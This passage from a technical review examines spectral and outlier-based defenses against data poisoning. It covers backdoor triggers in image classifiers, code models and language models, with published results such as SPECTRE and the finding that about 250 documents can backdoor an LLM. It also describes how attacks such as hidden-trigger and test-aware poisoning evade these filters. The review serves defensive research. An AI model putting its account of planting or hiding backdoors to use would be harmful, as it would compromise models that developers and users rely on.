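| All variables shift, total shift grows as d^(1/4) | 97.8% | 98.1% | 98.3% | 98.4% |
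| 10% of variables shift by a fixed amount | 89.4% | 92.3% | 99.0% | 99.6% |

The three middle rows follow the d^(1/4) law for Gaussian data. With the total squared shift fixed, power at 300 variables is only slightly above the false-positive rate. In the last row, the number of shifted variables rises from 2 to 30, so the total squared shift grows in proportion to d, faster than the noise.

Mixing types might be expected to reduce power further. Ferrari and Nicolodi tried three other mixes, shown here with the balanced one for the case in which all variables shift and the total squared shift doesn't grow with d:

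| Mix | Power, 20 variables | Power, 300 variables | False-positive rate, 300 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 72.8% | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| 40% normal, 40% skewed | 63.2% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| 70% categorical | 91.6% | 9.5% | 5.1% |
| 70% skewed | 47.9% | 13.5% | 9.3% |

The category-heavy mix had the highest power at 20 variables, so categories did not make outliers harder to find in this test. But all four mixes contain every type of variable, so the simulations can't isolate the effect of mixing. The differences probably arise because some types of variable have noisier scores than others. In clean data, Q has a variance of 24 for a normal variable and 1.33 for one of the three-category variables. The simulated shift adds the same average amount to both, so it stands out much more in the categorical scores.

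That comparison favors categories unrealistically because the simulations add the shift to the standardized moments rather than to the data. When 10% of variables shift, each standardized moment of an affected variable moves by 10. For a three-category variable, this adds 200 to Q on average, but the highest Q a real category can produce is 2, so no actual record could look like these outliers.

A more realistic outlier would take the rarest category in 10% of its variables. If all variables had these three categories and were independent, and the analyst knew the probabilities, power would still rise, from roughly 18% with 20 variables to roughly 92% with 300. The 18% is far below the 96% that Ferrari and Nicolodi report for their category-heavy mix.

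Skewed variables caused too many false alarms. In the skew-heavy mix, the false-positive rate rose from about 3.6% at 20 variables to 9.3% at 300, and reached 9.5% in one setting. The rate stayed close to 5% when Ferrari and Nicolodi used the true inverse correlation matrix, so the excess probably comes from estimating it. They suggest that skewness gives the scores heavier tails, which makes correlations harder to estimate. Adding x³ contributes to this, since Q then grows with the sixth power of an extreme value.

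### The need for a clean reference sample

The MDI method assumes a clean reference sample. Using the suspect data as the reference would allow masking. Suppose planted records make up 5% of the reference sample and all have the cash category. The estimated probability of cash then rises from 0.1% to 5.1%, and the category's contribution to the squared distance falls from 999 to about 19.

In an application to 1,391 financial firms, Ferrari and Nicolodi tried to use the score to clean the reference sample. They started with the 1,264 firms that had no recorded controversies, repeatedly held out 50 of them at random, and scored those against the rest. They then removed the three firms that the method flagged in at least half of the rounds in which they were held out. This can catch a few isolated outliers, but a large coordinated group would still influence the estimates in every round.

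Even a clean reference sample doesn't guarantee the intended false-positive rate. Ferrari and Nicolodi also tested the score on 184 leukemia patients with 461 genetic variables, using patients with a mutation linked to slower disease as the reference group. At a threshold meant to flag 1% of that group, the score flagged about 33% of held-out members, along with 82% of the patients without the mutation. Real biological variation may explain some of the excess, but each reference sample had only 82 patients for 461 variables. Many of the variables had been selected for the study because they differed between the two groups, so the 82% detection rate is not a fair estimate of power on new data.

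### Independent yes/no columns

None of these methods limits the damage from an adversary who changes only categories. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* proves such a limit for binary product distributions, the simplest categorical data, in which every column is yes or no and the columns are independent. The columns' probabilities of "yes" fully determine such a distribution.

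The spectral filter for Gaussian data compares the sample covariance with a known clean covariance. Here the analyst doesn't know the clean variances, because each one is p(1 − p) and p has to be estimated. But the columns of clean data are independent, so the covariance between any two different columns is zero. The algorithm therefore sets the diagonal of the sample covariance matrix to zero and checks the resulting matrix for large eigenvalues.

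Leaving the diagonal in place would hide the signal. With 5% contamination (ε = 0.05), the filter must detect eigenvalues of order ε·log(1/ε), which is about 0.15 ignoring the constant. A single clean column with p = 0.5 has a variance of 0.25, which already exceeds that level.

For example, suppose there are 1,000 yes/no columns with p = 0.5, and 5% of the records are planted, with a 0.6 probability of "yes" in every column. The share of "yes" in each column rises only from 50% to 50.5%. Each covariance between columns rises from zero to 0.000475, but together they produce an eigenvalue of about 0.47. The filter then removes records as it does for Gaussian data.

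With enough data, the error in the estimated vector of probabilities is at most of order ε√log(1/ε), the same order as for a Gaussian mean with known covariance. The proof requires about d⁴/ε² records, though this number was not optimized.

If no column is close to all "yes" or all "no", a small error in the probabilities also means that the whole estimated distribution is close to the true one. This doesn't hold for columns with rare values, because an error of 0.001 hardly matters when p is 0.5 but doubles a p of 0.001. For these columns, the paper uses a modified filter that divides each column by its estimated standard deviation and keeps the diagonal. The algorithm first drops every record that has a value rarer than ε/d, where d is the number of columns. With 1,000 columns and 5% contamination, that threshold is one in 20,000. Some of the dropped records may be genuine, but this step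 removes at most about a share ε of the data.

The guarantee for this case is weaker, bounding the total variation distance (the largest error in the probability of any event) at order √(ε·log(1/ε)), or about 0.39 at 5% contamination. *Agnostic Product Mixed State Tomography via Robust Statistics* (2025) improved this to order ε·log(1/ε), or about 0.15, also in polynomial time. The unavoidable error is of order ε, and the paper gives evidence that fast methods can't reach it, based on the same kind of query algorithms as for Gaussian data.

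These guarantees don't apply to one-hot columns, because those columns are not independent. Three equally common categories have covariances of −1/9 between their indicators, which produce an eigenvalue of −0.22 even in clean data. The filter uses the absolute value of an eigenvalue, so it could remove genuine records.

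## Do spectral tests find poisoned images in the training data of neural networks?

The guarantees for spectral filters assume that clean data have a known form, such as a Gaussian distribution or independent yes/no columns. Nobody knows the distribution of the representations that a neural network computes for photographs, so researchers need experiments to find out whether spectral tests work on them.

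Most of these experiments use attacks like BadNets, which add a small trigger to images from one class and label them as the target class. The defender has the whole training set but doesn't know the trigger or the target class. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) showed in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* that a spectral test can often find the poisoned images in CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of 5,000 training images each.

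### Why raw pixels show nothing

The test failed when Tran and colleagues applied it to the images themselves. A small trigger changes an image very little compared with how much photographs naturally differ. With color values from 0 to 1, changing one pixel moves a CIFAR-10 image by at most √3, or about 1.7, while two random photographs from the dataset are typically about 20 apart. The directions of greatest variance in the pixels therefore reflect things like brightness and background.

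During training, the trigger predicts the target label almost perfectly, so a network that learns the backdoor develops internal features that respond strongly to the trigger. In the later layers, the trigger can account for much of the difference between a poisoned image and the clean images in its class. Tran and colleagues offer this explanation as intuition rather than proof.

Tran and colleagues illustrated the test with 5,000 clean and 500 poisoned images. The lengths of the two groups' representation vectors overlapped substantially, and projecting the vectors onto a random direction didn't separate the groups either. Projecting them onto the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix separated the groups clearly. The test worked on many of the later layers, and they chose the layer where it removed the most poisoned images on average.

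### The spectral signature algorithm

Tran and colleagues call the excess variance that poisoned images leave in the representations a spectral signature. Their algorithm uses it as follows:

1. Train a network on the full dataset, including any poisoned images.
2. For each class, compute the representation of every image with that label and subtract the class average.
3. Find the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix of these representations.
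4. Score each image by its squared deviation along that eigenvector.
5. Remove the highest-scoring images from each class. The number to remove is 1.5 times an upper bound on the number of poisoned images.
6. Train a new network from scratch on the remaining images.

Unlike the spectral filter, this algorithm checks a single direction once and doesn't test whether the variance there is suspiciously large. It also removes images from every class. With an upper bound of 500 poisoned images, it would discard 750 images from each CIFAR-10 class, or 7,500 in total, and at least 7,000 of them would be clean.

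Tran and colleagues also proved a condition under which the test must work. Suppose a share ε of a class is poisoned, and neither the clean nor the poisoned images have a variance above σ² in any direction. The test separates the two groups if the squared distance between their means is at least

6σ²/ε.

The groups count as separated here if some cutoff along the top eigenvector has less than a fraction ε of the clean images beyond it and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned images short of it. As in the proof of the mean's certificate, the gap between the group means adds variance along its own direction, in this case more than 3σ² when ε is below one half. The variance within the groups adds at most σ² in any direction, so the top eigenvector must point largely along the gap. Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with finite variance, then limits how many images in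 either group can lie far from their group's mean.

The gap has to be at least 8.1σ for 500 poisoned images in a class of 5,500, and at least 15.7σ for 125 poisoned images. Since σ is the spread in the direction where the images vary most, large natural variation in an unrelated direction makes the condition harder to meet.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the measurements in the paper suggest that real attacks don't meet it. In one example, 500 planes with an added gray pixel, labelled as birds, moved the class's average representation by 6.2, which puts their own mean about 68 from the birds' mean. The largest standard deviation among the clean birds was about 17, so the gap was only 4σ. For 500 cars labelled as cats, it was 5.6σ. The variance along the top eigenvector still rose by about two thirds in the bird class and roughly tripled in the cat class.

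### Results on CIFAR-10

Tran and colleagues tried 18 backdoors on eight pairs of classes. The triggers were a single pixel, a small X or a small L, and each attack used either 250 or 500 poisoned images. Without a defense, the network misclassified 74% to 99.9% of test images with the trigger as the target class.

With 500 poisoned images, the test never left more than seven of them in the dataset. With 250, it left 57 in one case and at most 24 in the others. The retrained networks assigned images with the trigger to the target class at most 1.5 percentage points more often than a network trained on clean data. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 92% and 93%.

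In every run that left seven or more poisoned images, the backdoor had originally worked on fewer than 90% of test images. The run that left 57 had the least successful attack. This fits the explanation that training amplifies the trigger, because a network that has learned the backdoor less well also separates the poisoned images less clearly.

### Unusual but genuine images

The clean images in a class may also form groups, and the test could wrongly flag a small group as poison. To check this, Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into one class, "pets", and added cars with a trigger, labelled as pets. The test found all the poisoned cars. When they instead labelled pets with a trigger as cars, the test missed at most six of the poisoned images.

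This didn't convince one of the reviewers for NeurIPS, the conference that accepted the paper (NeurIPS, 2018). The reviewer wanted tests with benign outliers and with classes made up of clearly distinct groups, and noted that the paper hadn't considered how an adversary might try to evade the test. A class called "mammals", for example, might contain mostly dogs and a few bears. The top eigenvector could then point toward the bears, so the test would remove them and might miss poisoned images that differ in another direction. In the European genetic data, the covariance filter similarly removed genuine records of people from Turkey.

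### An attack that the test missed

In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020) designed poisoned images that carry correct labels and contain no visible trigger. To make one, they start with an image from the target class and change each color value by at most 16 out of 255, so that the network's representation of the image moves close to that of an image from another class with the trigger added. The attacker uses the trigger itself only after training.

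Saha and colleagues tested the attack on ten pairs of ImageNet classes, with 800 clean and 100 poisoned images in the target class. Adding the trigger to images from the other class lowered accuracy on them from 98.7% to 43.7%. They then ran the spectral signature test on the class they knew was poisoned and removed 135 images from it. In eight of the ten pairs, the test found none of the 100 poisoned images. In the other two, it found 55 and 8.

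Removing 135 images at random would have removed 15 poisoned ones on average, so in those eight pairs the poisoned images must have been closer to the class average along the top eigenvector than many clean images were.

One likely reason is that the network's representations were fixed, so training could not amplify any trace of the poison in them. Saha and colleagues took a network already trained on ImageNet and trained only its last layer. People often adapt existing networks this way, so the result matters in practice, but it doesn't show how well the test would work if the network learned its representations from the poisoned data.

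### Why the plain test fails when poisons are few

Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, found that the test can also miss a simple visible trigger. They changed one pixel in images of trucks, labelled them as deer and added them to CIFAR-10. The table shows how often the trigger worked after each defense, including their own method, SPECTRE:

| Poisoned images | No defense | Plain spectral test | SPECTRE |
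|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 0.1% |
| 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 0.0% |

With 125 poisoned images, the plain test made the backdoor stronger because it removed clean images and left the poisoned ones. The failure with 250 is surprising, since Tran and colleagues had removed most of the poisoned images in every attack of that size. The outcome probably depends heavily on the trigger and classes.

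According to Hayase and colleagues, the failure occurs because the direction that separates poisoned from clean images is often one in which clean images vary little. Sever has the same weakness. Suppose the clean variance is 100 along the top eigenvector and 1 in the direction of the poison. If 125 poisoned images among 5,125 are all shifted by 10 in that direction, they raise the variance there from 1 to about 3.4. The top eigenvector still points along the unrelated direction with variance 100.

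Whitening with the true clean covariance would remove this imbalance, and 3.4 would stand out.

The ordinary covariance matrix is unsuitable for whitening here because it includes the poisoned images. Whitening with it gives the dataset a variance of exactly 1 in every direction, including the direction of the poison. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) gives a constructed example in which the top eigenvector after such whitening is no more likely to point toward the poison than in any other direction.

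### How SPECTRE works

SPECTRE therefore estimates the clean covariance robustly. It applies these steps to the representations of the images in the suspected target class:

1. Subtract the class average and project the data onto the k directions of greatest variance.
2. Estimate the mean and covariance of the clean images in those k dimensions with the robust covariance filter from 2016.
3. Whiten all the images with these estimates.
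4. Score the images with quantum entropy scoring, which gives more weight to directions with excess variance, and remove the highest-scoring ones. As in the plain test, the number removed is 1.5 times the number of poisoned images.

The projection is necessary because each representation has 4,096 dimensions and each class has only 5,000 clean images, too few to estimate the roughly 8.4 million distinct entries of the covariance matrix accurately. Under the Marchenko–Pastur law, even clean data with equal variance in every direction would have sample variances ranging from 0.009 to 3.6 times the true variance, a factor of about 400. Robust estimation with a guarantee takes on the order of d²/ε² points, where d is the dimension and ε is the contaminated fraction. At 10% contamination, that is more than a billion images.

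Projecting the data onto k dimensions restores the guarantee only if k is very small. Ignoring constants and logarithms, 5,000 images at 10% contamination are enough to guarantee detection in about seven dimensions. Hayase and colleagues considered up to 100, so the evidence that SPECTRE works comes from experiments.

### No fixed number of dimensions works

A small k can discard the direction that separates the poisoned images, particularly in weak attacks. A large k can retain directions in which clean images have heavy tails, which distort the covariance estimate. Hayase and colleagues found that one attack with 31 poisoned images required at least 85 dimensions, while another with 500 required at most 55.

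SPECTRE therefore tries many values of k. For each one, it removes the suspected images, whitens the full class with the covariance of the images that remain, and calculates the average outlier score. It chooses the k with the highest average, since poisoned images should score highest when they had no part in the covariance estimate. The table shows the share of poisoned images removed across the attacks:

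| Number of dimensions | Average | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| Always 20 | 76.5% | 0% |
| Always 100 | 86.8% | 4.0% |
| Chosen automatically | 98.2% | 87.1% |
| Best possible for each attack | 98.6% | 90.3% |

To identify the target class, SPECTRE computes the same average score for every class and picks the class with the highest score. This choice was correct for every attack that worked on more than a third of test images.

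### Which steps matter

To see what each step contributes, Hayase and colleagues ran SPECTRE without whitening, and then with whitening based on the ordinary covariance. The table shows how many poisoned images each version removed in some of the attacks:

| Trigger | Poisoned images | No whitening | Ordinary covariance | Robust covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 471 | 471 | 500 |
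| One pixel | 250 | 131 | 203 | 249 |
| One pixel | 125 | 0 | 51 | 124 |
| Three pixels, one per image | 125 | 0 | 37 | 123 |
| Two wave patterns, one per image | 125 | 0 | 0 | 124 |

Whitening with the ordinary covariance gives all directions the same variance, so the entropy score should weight them equally. The score then amounts to the ordinary Mahalanobis distance in k dimensions, and the poisoned images partly mask themselves.

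In the last two rows, the attacker divides the poisoned images into groups and gives each group a different trigger, then uses all the triggers together at test time. This spreads the signature over several directions. With two groups and 500 poisoned images in total, the backdoor still worked 91% of the time after the plain test, compared with 0% after SPECTRE.

SPECTRE also removed every poisoned image in nine attacks that each used between 62 and 250 correctly labeled poisoned images. The plain test removed all of them in only two of the nine. In these attacks the network learned its representations from the poisoned data, unlike in the experiment by Saha and colleagues.

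### When the poisons are no longer a minority

Results look much worse in recent evaluations, which have used larger shares of poisoned data. Tamang reran the plain test on CIFAR-10 and a set of small chest X-rays, using a white square as the trigger (*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, 2026). With 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set poisoned, the AUROC fell to 54.5%, even though the backdoor worked 97% of the time.

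Tamang doesn't explain this failure, but it follows from the geometry of the test. His percentages refer to the whole training set, while the test examines one class at a time. Poisoning 10% of CIFAR-10 adds 5,000 images to a class that already has 5,000, so half the class is poisoned. The class average then lies halfway between the clean and poisoned groups, so their squared deviations from it don't distinguish them. When only a third of the class is poisoned, the poisoned group is twice as far from the average as the clean group.

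The published AUROC also understates how well the test ranks images within the target class. Tamang converts each score to a rank within its own class, so every clean class has as large a share of top ranks as the poisoned one. The last column below removes this effect by calculation from the published figures:

| Dataset | Poisoned share of training set | Poisoned share of target class | Published AUROC | AUROC within target class |
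|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1% | 4% | 98.6% | 100% |
| Chest X-rays | 5% | 16% | 94.0% | 100% |
| Chest X-rays | 10% | 28% | 89.4% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9% | 93.4% | 97% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 33% | 81.1% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 50% | 54.5% | 58% |

The plain test therefore worked well here until the poisoned images made up half the class. But clean classes also contain high ranks, which is a problem for a defender who doesn't know the target class. In one X-ray run with 235 poisoned images, the 235 highest-ranked images across both classes included only 31% of the poisoned ones.

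Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, tested SPECTRE in November 2026 and told it both the target class and the number of poisoned images. On average, it found 86% of the poisoned images on CIFAR-10, and 66% on both CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which have 100 and 200 classes. The lower averages mostly reflect the size of the classes. CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet have only 500 training images per class, so an attack that poisons 1% or 5% of the dataset can outnumber the clean images in its target class. The BadNets attack shows the effect:

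| Dataset | Poisoned images | Clean images in target class | Poisoned share of target class | Found by SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 5,000 | 9% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,500 | 500 | 83% | 82.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1,000 | 500 | 67% | 50.8% |

The published error rates imply that SPECTRE flagged as many images as there were poisoned ones. In the CIFAR-100 test, it found no more of the poisoned images than the 83% that flagging the same number at random would find. On Tiny ImageNet it did worse than chance and flagged nearly all of the 500 clean images. SPECTRE relies on a robust estimator, which describes the majority of the data, and most of the images in these tests were poisoned.

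In four tests on these two datasets, the poisoned images were a minority of the target class. SPECTRE found 56%, 85%, 89% and 100% of them.

The same problem affects *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses and reran 16 of the defenses. It reports that the plain spectral test often preserved accuracy on ordinary images but didn't make the attacks less successful. The attacks poisoned 0.5% to 20% of the training set. Even 0.5% of ImageNet is about 6,400 images, and if they all carry the same wrong label, they far outnumber the roughly 1,300 clean images in the target class. The result is therefore weak evidence about attacks that add only a few images. A defender could detect an attack with 6,400 such images more simply by counting the labels, since one class would be several times the size of the others.

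### Stealthier attacks and clean reference images

The CIFAR-10 results from Yang and colleagues are the better guide to how SPECTRE handles newer attacks. SPECTRE found more than 80% of the poisoned images in ten of the twelve attacks. It found 54% in the WaNet attack, which warps the image slightly instead of adding a pattern. It found 38% in the COMBAT attack, which trains a second network to generate the trigger and, in this test, altered half of the target class.

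Yang and colleagues propose SCR, a method that requires 30 clean images from each class. It approximates every training image's representation by a weighted average of the clean ones and subtracts this, which removes much of the natural variation within the class. It then looks for a shift that many of the remainders share. On each of the three datasets they tested, SCR found an average of more than 99.5% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged less than 2% of the clean ones. It flagged nothing in the unpoisoned datasets.

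When Yang and colleagues scored each image by the size of its remainder instead of looking for a shared direction, the proportion of poisoned images found on CIFAR-100 fell from 99.9% to 16%. SCR also uses the clean images to identify which group is genuine, so it still works when most of the class is poisoned. But someone has to verify those images, and 30 per class means 3,000 images for CIFAR-100 and 6,000 for Tiny ImageNet, each 6% of the size of the training set.

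### What the defender has to assume

A defender without clean images needs to know roughly how many images are poisoned. SPECTRE uses this number to estimate the covariance and to decide how many images to remove, and Hayase and colleagues gave it the true value. A defender who guesses too low may leave enough poisoned images for the backdoor to survive. The number needed depends on the attack. The one-pixel trigger stops working at about 64 poisoned images, whereas one of the attacks with correct labels worked 86% of the time with 62.

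If the user overestimates the number of poisoned images, the test removes clean ones too. Neither SPECTRE nor the plain spectral test can show that a dataset is clean, because both always remove the number of images the user sets.

SPECTRE also assumes that the clean representations are roughly Gaussian in the k dimensions it keeps. Its method of choosing k worked on CIFAR-10, but a class with several distinct groups would violate the assumption. Tamang's experiments with another method give some reason for concern. That method splits each class into two clusters and flags the smaller one if it is small enough. He tested it on clean CIFAR-10 data with five networks that differed only in their random starting point. It flagged 3.0% and 3.5% of all images for two of the networks and none for the other three, so genuine images can form suspicious groups in one network and not in another.

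Finally, the poisoned images must leave a signature. Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, measured how far ten attacks separate clean and poisoned images in a network's representations. They used the silhouette score, which is near 1 when two groups are far apart and near 0 when they overlap. These are the scores for three attacks that poisoned 0.3% of CIFAR-10, or 150 images:

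| Attack | How often the trigger works | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 0.36 |
| Adap-Patch | 92% | 0.05 |
| Narcissus | 99% | −0.01 |

Adap-Patch deliberately reduces the separation between poisoned and clean images, and Narcissus leaves the labels correct. Both backdoors worked even though, by this measure, the poisoned images overlapped almost completely with the clean ones. Tajalli and colleagues computed the score on a simplified map of the representations that can distort distances, so the groups might still differ in a direction that whitening would reveal. They also ran ten defenses, including SPECTRE and the plain spectral test, and the results depended on both the defense and the attack.

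Attacks that are hard to detect on one dataset may not work on another. With the same share of poisoned images, Adap-Patch worked 3% of the time on CIFAR-100 and less than 1% of the time on Tiny ImageNet. Narcissus worked 33% of the time on CIFAR-100 and 99% of the time on Tiny ImageNet.

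## Do these tests work on code and language-model data, where poisons may be very few?

A defender can run a spectral test on one class of images at a time, where the poisoned images make up a larger share than in the whole training set. Programs and web documents usually have no class labels, so the defender has to test the whole dataset at once, and the poisoned share stays as small as the attacker made it.

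### Spectral signatures on code models

An attacker can add a trigger to a program without changing what the program does, for example by inserting a line that never runs or renaming a variable. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) tested spectral signatures on such attacks in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*. They trained models to summarize Python functions in a sentence. Every poisoned function contained a trigger and had the same summary, which said that the function loads safely from disk.

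The fixed trigger is the same code in every poisoned example, the grammatical trigger is code generated at random from a set of rules, and the adaptive trigger is code that depends on the original function. Le and colleagues poisoned 1%, 5% or 10% of the data with each trigger. Without a defense, all nine attacks worked every time.

Earlier studies of code had mostly reused one configuration of the test, which scores examples along the top 10 eigenvectors and removes 1.5 times as many examples as the attacker poisoned. Le and colleagues varied the number of eigenvectors from 1 to 50, took the representations from either of two models, CodeBERT and CodeT5, and removed either 10% or 15% of the data. This gave 28 configurations, or 252 runs against the nine attacks. The table shows how often the trigger still worked after they removed the flagged examples and retrained the model:

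| Trigger | Poisoning rate | Usual settings | Best settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed | 5% | 98.25% | 28.07% |
| Fixed | 10% | 100% | 42.11% |
| Grammatical | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Grammatical | 5% | 100% | 4.29% |
| Grammatical | 10% | 100% | 99.02% |
| Adaptive | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive | 10% | 38.95% | 13.68% |

Le and colleagues describe the usual settings as suboptimal in six of the nine scenarios, with an average improvement of 41.67 percentage points. Their figures show an improvement in only five scenarios, averaging 50 points. Including a sixth scenario, which ties at 0%, lowers the average to 41.67.

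Finding the best settings also required retraining the model for each configuration and trying the trigger, which a real defender doesn't know. No configuration was best against every attack. At 1% poisoning, using ten or more eigenvectors cut the average attack success rate to 11%, compared with 98% for three or fewer. Similarly, in SPECTRE's image experiments, one of the weakest attacks was detectable only when the test kept many dimensions. Le and colleagues recommend using few eigenvectors at higher poisoning rates, but the difference in success rate was only 6 points at 5% poisoning and 2 points at 10%, well within the margins of error.

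They also tested a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder, with 1.5 billion parameters and 1% poisoning. Going from 10 to 50 eigenvectors cut the grammatical trigger's success rate from 100% to 50% and the adaptive trigger's from 25% to 12.5%, but the fixed trigger still worked every time. All of these rates are multiples of 12.5%, which suggests that there were very few test cases.

### Removing most of the poison may not be enough

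Researchers often judge a defense by its recall, the share of poisoned examples it removes. Across all the configurations, recall had a rank correlation of 0.31 with actual protection, compared with 0.76 for the share of the remaining data that was clean.

High recall can mislead because an attack may need only the few poisoned examples that a defense misses. Without a defense, all nine attacks worked every time, even those with just 1% poisoning. If an attacker poisons 10% of a dataset and the defender removes nine tenths of the poison, about 1% of the remaining data is still poisoned. Against the fixed trigger at 5% poisoning, the best configuration left a dataset that was 0.17% poisoned, which implies it removed about 97% of the poisoned examples, yet the trigger still worked 28% of the time. Against the adaptive trigger, removing about 94% of the poisoned examples stopped the attack completely.

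The size of the gap between the two correlations is harder to explain. If a share ε of the data is poisoned and the defender removes a share q of the data with recall R, the poisoned share of what remains is

ε(1 − R) / (1 − q).

With ε fixed and q at either 10% or 15%, both measures should rank the configurations in nearly the same order. But at 5% poisoning, the reported correlations are −0.05 for recall and 0.57 for the clean share, so the exact figures may be unreliable. A defender can't compute either measure without knowing which examples are poisoned.

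### Poisoned code without a trigger

Improta (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, studied an attack that uses no trigger, so the poisoned examples lack the shared feature a trigger would give them. Each training example pairs an English description with Python code. The attacker leaves the description unchanged and replaces secure code with code that does the same job but contains a security flaw, so the model learns to write insecure code for certain requests.

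Improta trained three models on about 1,200 examples and poisoned up to 20% of them. The spectral test flagged about a tenth of the examples even when none were poisoned. It did best with the CodeT5+ model at 20% poisoning, where half of the flagged examples were poisoned but the test found only a quarter of the poisoned examples. These two proportions combine to give an F1 score of 0.34, where a perfect detector would score 1. With CodeBERT at the same poisoning rate, only 3% of the flagged examples were poisoned, whereas flagging at random would have given 20%.

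One likely reason is that Improta took the representations from the encoder, the part of the network that reads the description. The attacker hadn't changed the descriptions, so little in the encoder's input distinguished poisoned examples from clean ones. The dataset was also small for the test. With 1,200 examples in 768 dimensions, the spike threshold implies that outliers making up 5% of the data would need a shared shift of more than 4 standard deviations to affect the top eigenvalue, even after perfect whitening.

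Semgrep, a program that searches code for known insecure patterns, found about 60% of the poisoned examples at every poisoning rate. Its F1 score rose from 0.40 at 5% poisoning to 0.70 at 20%, mainly because there were more poisoned examples to find and fewer clean ones to flag by mistake. At 5%, it flagged 35 of the 60 poisoned examples along with 80 clean ones. Semgrep searches for the flaw itself, so it doesn't depend on the poisoned examples forming a group, but it finds only flaws that someone has written a rule for.

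### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

Both code studies vary the percentage of poisoned data, but for language models the number of poisoned documents may matter more. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They used about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of training text per parameter, so the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

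The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and worked at every size with 250. Halving or doubling the clean text for the smaller models made little difference, and the backdoor appeared after training on a similar number of poisoned documents in each case.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a trained model to a task. In one experiment, training GPT-3.5 Turbo on 50 to 90 poisoned examples produced a backdoor that worked more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset contained 1,000 examples or 100,000.

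Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and Anthropic, which ran the study with two British institutes, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. Later training can weaken a backdoor. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, training on 100 corrective examples cut one backdoor's success rate to below 30%, but Souly and colleagues note that backdoors in some larger models have survived safety training.

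Getting poisoned documents into the training set is also difficult. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that an attacker would have to tamper with 100,000 to a million web pages for 250 poisoned documents to survive collection and filtering.

### What very small contamination fractions do to the tests

The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens. If clean documents have the same average length, ε is the same whether we count tokens or documents. The table gives ε and the gap between the clean and poisoned means at which the 6σ²/ε condition guarantees that a spectral test separates the groups. As before, σ is an upper bound on the spread within each group.

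| Training data | Poisoned items | ε | Gap that guarantees separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One CIFAR-10 class | 500 images | 9.1% | 8σ |
| Fine-tuning set of 100,000 examples | 90 examples | 0.09% | 82σ |
| 12 billion tokens (600-million-parameter model) | 250 documents | 0.0035% | 414σ |
| 260 billion tokens (13-billion-parameter model) | 250 documents | 0.00016% | 1,927σ |

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Tran and colleagues call its constants somewhat arbitrary, so the test may still work when the gap is below 1,927σ. But a guarantee that applies only above 1,927σ has no practical use. If the number of poisoned documents stays the same, the required gap doubles each time the dataset quadruples in size.

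The spike threshold is a better guide, because it marks where the signal disappears from the top eigenvalue. The largest training set would contain about 155 million documents of average length. Suppose each representation has 5,000 dimensions and the analyst can whiten the data perfectly. The 250 poisoned documents would then affect the top eigenvalue only if they shared a shift of more than about 59 standard deviations. Even a shift that large would raise the variance in its direction by only 0.6%, so the analyst would have to know the clean variance to better than 0.6%.

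With so few poisoned documents, a plain distance check would work better than a spectral test. If the clean data were Gaussian, a cutoff that flags one clean document in a million would catch half of the poisoned ones when they are shifted by about 22 standard deviations. Real web text has much heavier tails, though, so the check would also flag many unusual but genuine documents.

False positives then become a serious problem. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for datasets that combine several types of data, such as images and text. On average, it removed 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. A filter with those rates would flag about 246 poisoned documents and 8.4 million clean ones among the 155 million documents. About one in 34,000 flagged documents would be poisoned, too few to find by hand.

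Deleting everything the filter flagged could still make sense. The developer would lose about 5% of the text, and only four poisoned documents would remain, far fewer than the 100 that failed to create a backdoor. This depends on recall staying high when poisoned documents are extremely rare, which is doubtful for any filter that relies on patterns those documents share.

Published evaluations often omit the false-positive rate at the threshold the defense would use. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) found this omission in 12 of 21 evaluations of defenses for a related problem, poisoned documents that a language model looks up while answering a question.

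### Poisoned data designed to pass a known test

An attacker who knows which test the defender uses can design poisoned data to pass it. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) cites 2022 work in which Pang Wei Koh, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang did this on simple classification tasks. They defeated several defenses, including distance checks and a spectral check.

Draganov and colleagues tested their own attack on language models, using poisoned examples that look like ordinary answers. None of the 11 data-level defenses they tried, including spectral signatures and SPECTRE, reliably stopped it. But in most of the experiments every example in the dataset was poisoned, and outlier tests can't be expected to work without a clean majority, so this is weak evidence about rare poisons. The attack's success also depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their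 number, so Souly and colleagues' finding that an attack needs a near-constant number of poisoned examples doesn't apply to every attack.

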